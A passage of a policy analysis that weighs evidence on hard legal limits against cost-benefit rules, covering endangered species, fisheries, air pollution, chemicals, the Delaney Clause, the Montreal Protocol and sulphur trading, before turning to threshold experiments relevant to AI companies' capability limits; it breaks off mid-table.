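The best-known figure in favour of the Endangered Species Act is that more than 99 percent of the species it protects have avoided extinction. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) is the source of this figure. It covers all 1,747 American species, subspecies and separate populations ever listed under the Act, excluding those listed in error, and classes 97 as extinct or possibly extinct. Nobody had seen 71 of these since before they were listed, so the Act could not have saved them. Of the other 26, four are classed as extinct and 22 as possibly extinct. If all 26 are gone, the survival rate is still about 98 percent.

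Most of these species would probably have survived without the Act, however. Greenwald and colleagues assumed that an unprotected species had a 67 percent chance of dying out within a century, and the average species had been protected for 25 years. The expected loss without the Act is:

0.67 × 0.25 = about 17 percent

On their assumption, about 83 percent of the species would have survived without the Act. They estimate that the Act prevented roughly 291 extinctions, but this depends on a 67 percent extinction risk, which comes from species on an international list. If the true risk were 20 percent, the Act would have prevented fewer than 90 extinctions, although just as many listed species would be alive today.

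All four researchers worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns and sues to protect species. *The Endangered Species Act at 50* (2023), from the Western Caucus Foundation, a critic of the Act, attributes more than half of 62 official recoveries mainly to errors in the data used to list the species. If that is right, some species counted as recovered were never in danger.

It is equally weak evidence that few listed species have recovered fully, which opponents also point out. Greenwald and colleagues cite a study of birds whose recovery plans allowed an average of 63 years for recovery, but the birds had been protected for only 36.

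### Listing with and without money

A better test compares listed species with similar species left off the list. Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2006) did this in *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* for 135 listed and 295 unlisted vertebrates, all endangered in 1993. They matched each listed species with the four unlisted ones most like it in size, type of animal, degree of danger and scientific attention. They also matched on the environmental voting records of politicians from the states where the species lived, because politics had influenced early listings. They compared how much each species' status had changed by 2004, on a scale from 0 (extinct) to 5 (least endangered).

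On average, listing made no clear difference. But the quarter of listed species that received the most money, about 95 percent of all recovery spending in the sample, improved by almost half a point more than their matches. The other listed species did worse than theirs, by about half as much. The economists also estimated how listing changed each species' chances, in percentage points:

| | Chance of becoming more endangered | Chance of becoming less endangered |
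| --- | --- | --- |
| All listed species | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| Listed with substantial funding | −9.6 | +8.4 |
| Listed without it | +11.5 | −7.4 |

Listing a species could do harm if it gives landowners a reason to destroy habitat. A landowner who expects a protected woodpecker to move into his pines may cut them first, because he might not be allowed to later. Ferraro and colleagues cite studies of red-cockaded woodpeckers and pygmy owls that fit this explanation, though they doubt that two cases are representative of the whole country.

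Neither result is secure. Some hidden difference between the listed species and their matches could explain the harm from listing without funding more easily than it could explain the benefit of funding. But that benefit was no longer clear when the economists used another measure of how species were faring, and agencies may have spent most on the species they expected to recover. The study is still much better evidence than a survival rate, and it does not support the idea that a legal limit is enough by itself.

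### Protection that came late

Ciriacy-Wantrup thought conservation cost little if people acted in time. American officials seldom have, according to *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022). Among species listed for protection between 1985 and 1991, the median population at listing was 1,075 for vertebrates and fewer than 120 for plants. The paper found no significant change in population size at listing for species listed from 1992 to 2020.

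The law allows two years for a decision on whether to list a species. The median wait was 5.9 years for first petitions made between 1992 and 1999, and 9.1 years for those made in the following decade. It fell to 3.0 years for those made after 2009, but that figure is probably too low because it leaves out species that were still waiting in 2020. The list more than quadrupled between 1985 and 2020, while funding per species fell by nearly half.

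Delay explains many of the Act's failures. Greenwald and colleagues found population counts for 19 of the 26 species that disappeared after they were listed. Thirteen of those 19 had fewer than 100 individuals left at listing, including eight with fewer than ten. Another 47 species died out while waiting for protection. The full waiting list could be much longer than the official one. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration*, published in January 2026, identifies 2,204 unlisted species that merit consideration.

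The Act's threshold takes effect only after a species is nearly gone, so its record cannot show what an earlier threshold would achieve. The record is stronger evidence against setting limits late than against making them firm.

### Catch limits in America and Europe

Fisheries allow a closer comparison, because governments on both sides of the Atlantic manage similar fish with similar scientific advice.

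In 2006 Congress told the regional councils that manage American fisheries to set a yearly catch limit for nearly every stock. Many council members come from the fishing industry, and Congress barred the councils from setting a limit higher than their scientific advisers recommended, even to prevent economic hardship. Councils also had to plan what they would do if boats exceeded the limit.

The National Marine Fisheries Service reports that the share of assessed stocks being fished too hard fell from about 17 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2023. The share already depleted fell less, from about 24 percent to 18 percent, partly because fish need time to breed. These improvements were not all due to the 2006 law, since an earlier law had already required councils to rebuild depleted stocks, usually within ten years.

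Any error in the science behind a binding limit carries over into the limit. Managers of the Gulf of Maine cod fishery followed the scientists' advice, but the scientists repeatedly overestimated how many cod there were while the water warmed unusually fast, and the stock fell to a few percent of its target size.

European ministers had no such constraint. They negotiated quotas every December and could exceed the scientists' advice. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that from 2001 to 2015, ministers set about seven in ten quotas above that advice. The average excess was about 20 percent, though it shrank over the period.

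European stocks still improved. In the north-east Atlantic, the share being fished too hard fell from about three quarters in the early 2000s to about 40 percent by the late 2010s. Ministers were still exceeding the advice, but by less, and governments had also paid owners to scrap boats. The United States ended up with a much lower share, as one would expect if binding limits work better. But the two regions started from different positions, and European governments had to bargain with one another over shared fish.

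Experience in the Mediterranean suggests that even a loose catch limit may be better than none. The EU set no quotas for most species there, and fishing pressure stayed at roughly twice the sustainable level through most of the 2010s. The region also has many small boats and landing places, which would make any rule harder to enforce.

### What rebuilt fish stocks

The best cross-country evidence comes from a 2021 study by Michael Melnychuk and colleagues, who reconstructed when governments introduced each management measure for nearly 300 fish stocks around the world and looked for changes afterwards. Fishing pressure usually fell soon after a government adopted a plan to rebuild a depleted stock, but the fish took longer to recover. Stocks also tended to do better where governments combined several measures, such as regular surveys, catch limits and rules fixed in advance for cutting the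 catch.

It is hard to separate the effect of a catch limit from the effects of the measures that accompany it. A government that sets a strict quota usually also pays for surveys, puts observers on boats and prosecutes people who cheat. Ray Hilborn and colleagues reported in 2020 that regions with little fisheries management had about three times the fishing pressure of intensively managed ones and half the abundance of fish. Richer countries can afford more of all these measures.

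Whether a fishing quota succeeds can depend on when officials introduce it, just as timing matters for listed species. In a 2013 study of overfished stocks, Philipp Neubauer and colleagues found that moderately depleted stocks could recover quickly once fishing fell. Stocks with a long history of heavy fishing took longer, and their recovery times were much less predictable.

### Marine mammals under removal limits

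American whales, dolphins and seals have had removal limits since 1994. In 2013, Joe Roman and colleagues found that the population trend was unknown for about 70 percent of these stocks. Among the rest, growing stocks outnumbered shrinking ones by nearly four to one. *Marine mammals and sea turtles listed under the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, a 2019 study, found that most of the listed populations it examined were growing.

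Removal limits cannot explain all of this growth. Congress had banned most killing of marine mammals in 1972, and whaling nations had stopped hunting several species before that. Many populations were already recovering when officials calculated the first limits.

The harbour porpoise shows the effect of enforcement more clearly. In the mid-1990s, fishing nets off the eastern United States killed more than a thousand porpoises a year, well over twice the limit. A breach obliges officials to bring together fishermen, scientists and conservationists to write a plan, but it does not automatically close the fishery. From 1999 the plan closed some areas at certain times and required many boats to fit their nets with pingers, which make a noise that keeps porpoises away. Deaths soon fell below the limit. Then many crews stopped using working pingers, and by the mid-2000s deaths were above the limit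 again, although the formula for setting it had not changed.

The limit on deaths of North Atlantic right whales has failed more plainly. It is less than one a year, yet ships and fishing gear have killed several whales in most recent years, some of them in Canadian waters. The population fell from about 480 in 2011 to fewer than 400 a decade later. When courts pressed officials to restrict lobster fishing, whose ropes can entangle the whales, Congress declared in December 2022 that the fishery's existing rules would count as compliance until the end of 2028. The Act had no exemption the industry could use, so the industry's supporters obtained one from Congress, as Tellico's supporters had.

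### What a fair test would need

To isolate the effect of a legal limit, researchers would have to vary it while keeping money, enforcement and the starting population the same. The waiting list for the Endangered Species Act offers a way to do this. Officials cannot list every deserving species at once, so they could draw lots among equally endangered ones to decide which to list first. A second draw could decide which receive recovery money, giving four groups:

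| | No recovery money | Recovery money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet listed | What happens without help | Effect of money alone |
| Listed | Effect of the limit alone | Effect of both together |

Researchers would count every population before the draw and for decades afterwards, and check whether landowners and agencies obeyed the law. Leaving an endangered species unprotected by lot may be less objectionable than it seems, because officials already leave species waiting for years and could take the most urgent cases out of the draw.

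This would still only compare a limit with no limit. Testing a hard cap against case-by-case weighing would require a group of officials with the same budget and enforcement powers who protected species only as far as the benefits exceeded the cost. None of the studies of listing includes such a group. The fisheries studies don't either, since a European quota set 20 percent above the advice came from bargaining, not from an economist's calculation that the extra fish were worth the risk.

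A fair test of catch limits would also have to include fish stocks that nobody assesses. Most of the evidence comes from stocks that scientists assess regularly, and a government that pays for those assessments is probably managing its fish better than most.

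## What fixed limits and cost-benefit rules did for air, chemicals and the ozone layer

Pollution law allows a closer comparison than species or fisheries law does, because in the 1970s the US Congress gave one agency both kinds of rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to ignore cost when it sets national air standards, but for forty years it had to weigh cost before restricting an industrial chemical.

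### Air standards that ignore cost

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. After EPA revised its ozone standard in 1997, industry groups argued that this wording gave the agency powers that belong to Congress, according to Ballotpedia's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*. They also argued that EPA should consider cost. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2001. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, thought the Court had read the Act correctly, and noted that agencies may still consider cost under other laws unless Congress has clearly forbidden it.

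Cost does matter later. States can consider it when they decide which factories and vehicles to clean up, and Congress has given the most polluted cities many extra years to comply.

A standard based only on health makes sense for a pollutant that is harmless below some level. But EPA now treats none of the six pollutants it regulates this way as having such a level. Any limit above zero therefore leaves some people at risk, and a limit of zero would close most industry and transport. Health evidence can show how many people each limit would protect, but not how much protection is enough. The law professors Livermore and Revesz (2014) call this the stopping-point problem in *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards*.

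It arises even when officials believe that a safe level exists, as they did when they set the first standard for lead in 1978. They wanted 99.5 percent of young children to have less than 30 micrograms of lead in each decilitre of blood, which meant keeping the average at 15. They attributed 12 of those 15 to other sources, such as old paint. Each microgram of lead in a cubic metre of air added about 2 to the blood, so the limit for air was:

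(15 − 12) / 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre

Some studies put the other sources at 14.4 instead of 12, which would have made the limit 0.3, a fifth of the one EPA chose. Officials could also have protected 99.9 percent of children instead of 99.5. By EPA's count, its choice left about 20,600 children in central cities above the level it considered safe, and nothing in the health evidence justified accepting that number rather than a smaller one.

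### Weaker than the sums would support

Livermore and Revesz found that stricter limits than EPA's most recent standards for lead, nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide, particles and ozone would have brought larger net benefits. They used the cost-benefit studies that EPA prepares for each standard but may not use in setting it. Most people on both sides of the *Whitman* case had assumed that ignoring cost would produce stricter standards.

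EPA cut the lead standard to 0.15 in 2008. Its study gave these yearly net benefits, in millions of dollars, using the midpoint of each range:

| Limit for lead | Future discounted at 3% | Future discounted at 7% | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 2,660 | 539 | 1,600 |
| 0.15 (chosen) | 3,825 | −60 | 1,882 |
| 0.10 | 4,855 | −205 | 2,325 |

The strictest lead limit ranks best at a 3 percent discount rate and worst at 7 percent. The ranking depends largely on the rate because much of the benefit is the higher intelligence of children who breathe less lead, and that benefit builds up over decades.

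The 2015 ozone standard is a similar case. EPA chose a limit of 70 parts per billion, with estimated net benefits of about $3 billion a year outside California, over a limit of 65, with $6.5 billion. These figures are again midpoints. At the low end of EPA's range, the stricter limit would have brought $15 billion of benefits for $16 billion of costs, while the chosen one would still have had positive net benefits. Before the decision, Livermore and Revesz had argued for a limit of 60 in *EPA's Ozone Standard Is Insufficiently Stringent, Not Overly Expensive* (2015). EPA's study of its 2008 ozone standard was an exception to the pattern, because it suggested that the standard was too strict.

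Livermore and Revesz offer two explanations. The first is that officials who set a standard for one pollutant do not count the benefits of reducing others, even though reductions in fine particles accounted for about two thirds of the health benefits of the 2015 ozone standard. Livermore and Revesz also suspect that officials consider cost anyway but can't say so, which means nobody can check their reasoning. In *Rethinking Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Guzy (2016) rejected the idea that officials secretly consider cost and argued that the existing system had worked well. In *What Appears Obvious Is Not Necessarily So*, Katzen (2016) found Livermore and Revesz convincing.

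They propose that EPA set each standard at the health-based level or the level with the largest net benefits, whichever is stricter. Environmentalists would gain from this, but the rule is one-sided, because cost-benefit analysis could only tighten a health-based standard. Someone who believed in cost-benefit analysis for its own sake would also loosen a standard that cost more than it was worth.

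American air is far cleaner than it was in 1970, but air standards are only one reason, and the history of lead shows how hard it is to tell how much they contributed. Most of the lead in the air came from petrol. In 1985 EPA ordered refiners to remove about 90 percent of the lead still in petrol, after a study put the benefits at roughly three times the cost, even without counting the effect on adults' blood pressure. EPA based that order on costs and benefits, but it produced much of the reduction needed to meet the air standard for lead, which was set without weighing them.

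### The asbestos ban of 1989

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but EPA had to weigh the economic effects and choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection.

EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose fibres cause cancer when people inhale them. It reviewed more than a hundred studies and in 1989 ordered manufacturers to phase out sales of nearly all asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, and to cost between $450 million and $800 million.

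In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of EPA's asbestos ban. The judges agreed that asbestos was dangerous but found that EPA had compared the ban only with adding no new rules. They wanted EPA to weigh the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the mildest, such as a warning label, before resorting to a ban.

The average cost of the ban was about $2 million to $5 million for each life saved, but the cost varied widely between products. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had also banned some products that had no good substitute, and had declined to study whether the substitutes for others might themselves cause cancer. Anyone who wants to weigh costs and benefits at the margin could reasonably object on these grounds.

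The judges also objected that EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, so the early cutoff seems to have made the ban look worse than it was. A 20-year-old who started work when the judges ruled would still have been at risk more than thirty years after the count ended. EPA wanted to treat lives saved after 2000 as an extra, unmeasured benefit. The judges replied that such benefits could tip a close case but were not "a trump card", and that EPA should have counted over a longer period.

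According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the Act unusable after this decision, and EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals. But the Act required officials not only to weigh costs and benefits but also to prove that every milder option would fail, and it required judges to demand "substantial evidence", a tougher test than most agencies face. The same weighing could have produced a ban if the law had made manufacturers prove that their products were worth the risk. Economists who defend weighing rarely say who should lose when the evidence is incomplete, and in this case the burden of proof mattered at least as much as the weighing.

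American asbestos consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 1,000 by the late 2010s, even though the ban collapsed. A 1973 Fifth Circuit decision had opened the way for injured workers to sue manufacturers (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*), and the cost of those lawsuits probably reduced consumption more than any EPA rule did.

### What the 2016 reform changed

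In 2016 Congress told EPA to decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", and dropped the words "least burdensome" from the law. EPA must now restrict a chemical enough that its risk is no longer unreasonable, though it can consider cost when choosing how. It can also exempt a critical use for a limited time if no safer alternative is feasible, taking cost into account.

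EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported. Companies that make chlorine with it have up to twelve years to convert their last plants. The Trump administration reconsidered the ban but dropped that effort in July 2025. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. It found that neither the industry groups, who wanted a looser rule, nor the unions and health groups, who wanted a stricter one, had properly shown that the rule harmed them. The judges did not consider whether the ban was justified. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings, which can still harm the people who repair or demolish them.

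The same court had decided another case on its merits two months earlier. Methylene chloride is a solvent whose fumes have killed workers stripping paint. EPA's 2024 rule prohibited 40 of its 53 uses and strictly controlled the rest, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The rule would have cut the permitted exposure over an eight-hour shift from 25 parts per million to 2. On 15 September 2026 the court struck down the rule and the finding of risk behind it. EPA had assessed the chemical's risk as a whole, but the judges wanted a finding for each use. They also found too little evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment.

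In 2020, during President Trump's first term, EPA found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The agency can therefore try again, but until it does, none of the 2024 limits applies. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) stresses that EPA must still meet the "substantial evidence" test, which Congress left in place when it removed cost.

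In May 2026, however, a different appeals court ordered EPA to tighten its limits on the flame retardant decaBDE or justify them better (Borst, *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*, 2026). Officials can also retreat from a rule without losing in court. EPA obtained a pause in a lawsuit over the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene so that it could revise its rule (Bloomberg Law, *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*, 2025). Since 2016 EPA has issued bans that it would not have attempted before, but only some have lasted.

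### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress adopted a much simpler rule for food, the Delaney Clause, which bars any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The clause doesn't refer to the dose, and regulators may not weigh the additive's benefits.

At that time, chemists could often detect a substance only if it made up about one part in a million. By the 1980s they could detect one part in a billion or less. Laboratories were also testing more and more chemicals by feeding large doses to rats and mice, and about half of the chemicals tested caused tumours. As a result, the clause now applied to traces that nobody in Congress had known were there, although its wording had not changed.

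Regulators tried to exempt tiny risks, but judges ruled that they couldn't. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against the approval of Orange No. 17, a dye covered by a matching clause for colours. The government estimated that the dye's lifetime cancer risk was no more than one in 19 billion. At that risk, if everyone then alive had used the dye, the expected number of cancer cases would have been at most about a quarter of one.

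Pesticides made the clause even harder to defend. EPA could weigh risks against benefits for residues on fresh tomatoes, but if processing concentrated the residue in tomato paste, the residue counted as an additive. The clause could then block a new pesticide with a minute risk of cancer while farmers kept using an older one that was more dangerous in other ways. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 1987 that applying a single negligible-risk limit to all food could greatly reduce people's exposure.

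EPA tried to follow that advice, but in 1992 another appeals court ruled that it had to apply the clause as written. Many pesticides faced a ban, and in 1996 Congress replaced the clause for pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The new standard adds up exposure from food, water and the home, and normally includes an extra tenfold margin for children. It can allow a trace of pesticide in tomato paste where the clause allowed none, but it is stricter for many fresh foods than the old balancing of risks and benefits.

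Congress had already made one exception in 1977, when saccharin faced a ban under the clause. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Other additives still fall under the clause. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw its approval of Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats by a process that the agency said does not occur in humans.

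When a cap is set at zero, the smallest amount anyone can measure becomes the limit, so the limit tightens as instruments improve. If Congress had set a limit above zero, such as one cancer in a million lifetimes, better instruments would have made the rule easier to apply. The planetary boundary for chemical pollution, which scientists set at zero untested substances, could have the same problem.

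### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that saved the ozone layer, also aimed to eliminate the main chemicals it covered, but in stages and with exceptions. Governments signed it in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole and before anyone had firmly established the hole's cause. They tightened the schedule for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which did the most damage, twice in five years.

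| Year of agreement | What richer countries promised on CFCs |
| --- | --- |
| 1987 | Cut to half of the 1986 level by 1999 |
| 1990 | Stop by 2000 |
| 1992 | Stop by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and a fund supplied by richer countries paid their extra costs. Hampicke had roughly this in mind when he asked for whom a cost was unacceptable. Members can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote. The decision binds every member without a new treaty.

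A country could continue a banned use only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. A panel of experts reviewed each request before the members decided, and each exemption covered a stated amount and period. The most important exemption allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers. It shrank as drug companies developed new inhalers, and ended about twenty years after the general ban.

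Exemptions for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, were easier to get because a country could claim that losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption". For 2005, the year richer countries were supposed to phase it out, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its former use, much of it for strawberries and tomatoes. These exemptions also shrank, but over more than a decade. The ban never covered fumigating goods for quarantine.

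The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a government that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Enforcement was imperfect, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Monitoring stations could measure the gas in the air, so nobody had to rely on China's own reports.

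The 2022 international assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of controlled ozone-depleting substances. If they keep to the treaty, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery takes this long because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

Supporters of hard caps often cite the Protocol, but supporters of cost-benefit analysis can too, because its estimated benefits were so much larger than its costs that either approach would justify it. A US government analysis in the 1980s put the benefits to the country, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than a hundred times the costs. Substitutes then turned out to be cheaper than expected, and some electronics companies saved money by cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigning them to need no cleaning.

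Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to reduce those as well. The judges in the asbestos case had reason to ask EPA to consider what would replace the banned product.

### The sulphur dioxide cap

European negotiators based their cuts in acid rain on critical loads, whereas the US Congress picked a round number. In 1990 it decided to reduce annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level, and it capped emissions from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year. Legislators from coal states bargained for extra permits for plants in their states.

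Each permit allowed one ton of emissions, and companies could trade permits or save them for later. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold their spare permits to plants with higher costs. Monitors in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously. A company without enough permits automatically paid $2,000 and lost one of the next year's permits for each excess ton. It could avoid this only by buying permits from another company, which left the total number unchanged. Almost every company complied. Emissions from power plants fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, well below the cap.

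Trading lowered the cost, but by less than its supporters sometimes claim. In 2000 Curtis Carlson and colleagues estimated that it could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform standard. In 2018 Ron Chan and colleagues put the saving in 2002 at only about $200 million. Cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive even without trading. Chan's team also found that trading had moved pollution towards more populated places, and that the resulting harm to health was several times larger than the saving. A permit covered a ton of sulphur dioxide wherever it was emitted, although a ton does more damage near a large city than in open country.

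The cap was also far too loose by cost-benefit standards. The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported in 2013 that the programme brought benefits of at least $59 billion a year for $2 billion or less. Nearly all the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which Congress had hardly considered when it set out to protect lakes. Congress never lowered the cap. EPA tried to tighten it through a separate rule in 2005, but a court found that rule unlawful, and the permit market later collapsed. By Weitzman's formula, a tax might have been a better choice than the cap, but either would have needed somebody with the power to update it.

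### Changing the weights

A government that weighs costs and benefits can change the result without changing the law, by changing what it counts. For example, American officials put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $40 under President Obama, between $1 and $7 in Trump's first term, and $190 in EPA's analyses by the end of 2023.

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency did this in its analysis for a rule that weakened limits on gas-burning turbines, and The New York Times reported in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) that the change would apply to all proposals from EPA's air office. EPA said its earlier estimates had given "a false sense of precision" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, 2026).

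The estimates are uncertain. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation* (2025) argues that the evidence linking fine particles to deaths has statistical weaknesses that EPA's large benefit figures hide. The research institute Resources for the Future disagrees, and *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that EPA had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to give a range. Leaving the benefit out while still counting the costs treats it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong and more precise than any of the old estimates.

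EPA estimated in 2015 that, outside California, the stricter ozone limit of 65 parts per billion would bring $22.5 billion in benefits and $16 billion in costs. All of those benefits came from less ozone and fewer particles, so under the new policy the same limit would appear to cost the country a net $16 billion a year.

EPA's treatment of vehicle emissions raised similar objections. The agency said that ending greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, found that this figure left out every benefit of the standards. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis that corrected EPA's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion instead of the projected gain.

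Judges may offer little protection. They require EPA to consider both costs and benefits, but a former head of the agency's air office told NPR that judges have not decided how it should do so (Bracewell, 2026).

The national air standards have held up better because their legal basis never included the dollar values. In 2024 EPA lowered the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. The Trump administration asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit, and in June 2026 the court refused (Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). Industry groups and 25 states have since appealed to the Supreme Court. Officials can still be slow to enforce a limit they dislike. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA committed to a February 2027 deadline for listing the areas that exceed the new limit only after another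 court order.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Type of rule | Exit | Enforcement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US endangered species | Nearly absolute limit | Committee, or an act of Congress | Courts and wildlife officials, who rarely stop projects | Few extinctions after listing; clearest gains where money followed |
| US fish catches since 2006 | Cap at or below scientific advice | None for economic hardship | Yearly limits and planned responses to overfishing | Stocks fished too hard fell from 17% to 6% |
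| EU fish quotas, 2001–2015 | Bargained quota | Ministers could exceed the advice | Uneven | Improved, but far more overfishing than in the US |
| US air standards | Limit that ignores cost | Long deadlines | State plans and lawsuits | Much cleaner air; limits often weaker than cost-benefit analysis supports |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Balancing, with the burden on EPA | Not needed | Courts demanded strong evidence | Asbestos ban failed; few other restrictions |
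| US chemicals since 2016 | Risk finding that ignores cost | Temporary exemptions for critical uses | Courts demand the same evidence | Asbestos ban stands; solvent rule struck down |
| Delaney Clause for pesticides | Zero | None, until Congress acted | Lax until a 1992 ruling | Congress replaced it in 1996 |
| Montreal Protocol | Scheduled phase-out | Reviewed exemptions | Trade bans, funding and air monitoring | Nearly 99% phased out; ozone recovering |
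| US sulphur dioxide | Bargained cap with trading | Buying permits | Smokestack monitors and automatic fines | Emissions fell well below the cap |

The type of rule explains only a modest part of these results. The Delaney Clause and the Montreal Protocol both aimed at zero, yet the clause became unworkable and the Protocol is among the most successful treaties ever signed. The Protocol limited production of a few named chemicals by a small number of companies, whereas the clause covered any trace of any carcinogen that a laboratory might find. European fish quotas and the American sulphur cap were both political bargains, but under the sulphur cap power companies had monitors in their smokestacks and faced automatic fines.

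Governments also choose strict limits more readily where compliance is cheap. They agreed to phase out CFCs once manufacturers expected to sell substitutes, but they have no comparable treaty for carbon dioxide. Strict limits therefore succeeded partly because they were applied to easier problems. A list of nine well-known, mostly American cases cannot separate the effect of the rule from the difficulty of the problem.

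The type of rule seems to have affected how easily each limit could be changed. Officials could rewrite a cost-benefit calculation within a year of taking office, but they could not so easily undo an air standard that was never based on one. The same rigidity kept the sulphur cap at 8.95 million tons long after economists had found that a lower cap would save many more lives. The Montreal Protocol avoided both problems because no single government could loosen its schedule, but a two-thirds vote could tighten it.

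## Whether a threshold restrains competitors

Countries kept to the Montreal Protocol partly because no member could loosen it alone. An AI company that stops at its own capability threshold can't be sure its rivals will stop too. Some people hope that fear of catastrophe will restrain all developers without a treaty. Economists have tested a version of this idea in laboratory experiments.

### A game with poker chips

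For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and another €20 that they could not spend but could lose. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each student received 5 cents for every chip in the pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every student lost €15.

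The chips stood for cuts in emissions, though the students did not know this. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but nobody had to keep a pledge. Ten groups played each of four versions. If something was unknown, a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had bought their chips.

| What the players did not know | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought |
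| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (threshold of 150, loss of €15) | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation broke down when groups didn't know where the threshold was. Of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a one-in-five chance of avoiding it, and all four suffered the loss.

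When players knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one player bought far fewer. When only the threshold was unknown, players proposed higher targets, but 82 percent bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

### Why a blurred threshold fails

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine players have bought 15 each. The tenth has bought 14 and is considering one more. The chip costs €1 and pays her back 5 cents, so not buying it would save her 95 cents, but the group would miss the threshold and she would lose €15. She buys the chip, and so would anyone else in her position. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." The players still need to talk first, because one player's 20 chips cannot reach the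 threshold if nobody else buys any.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The other nine have bought 20 chips each and she has bought 19. A twentieth chip would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her, and would pay her 5 cents, so she would get back 20 cents for her euro. The group would get back €2, so everyone would be better off if everyone bought, but each player does better by keeping the money.

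The same arithmetic gives the widest range of uncertainty at which cooperation should survive:

Widest range = X / (c − b)

- X is what each player loses if the group falls short, here €15.
- c is the cost of an expensive chip, here €1.
- b is what a chip pays its buyer, here €0.05.

The predicted dividing line is 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with ranges on either side of that line, again using ten groups of ten for each range.

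| Where the threshold could be | What the last €1 chip saves its buyer, on average | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought what they pledged, or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
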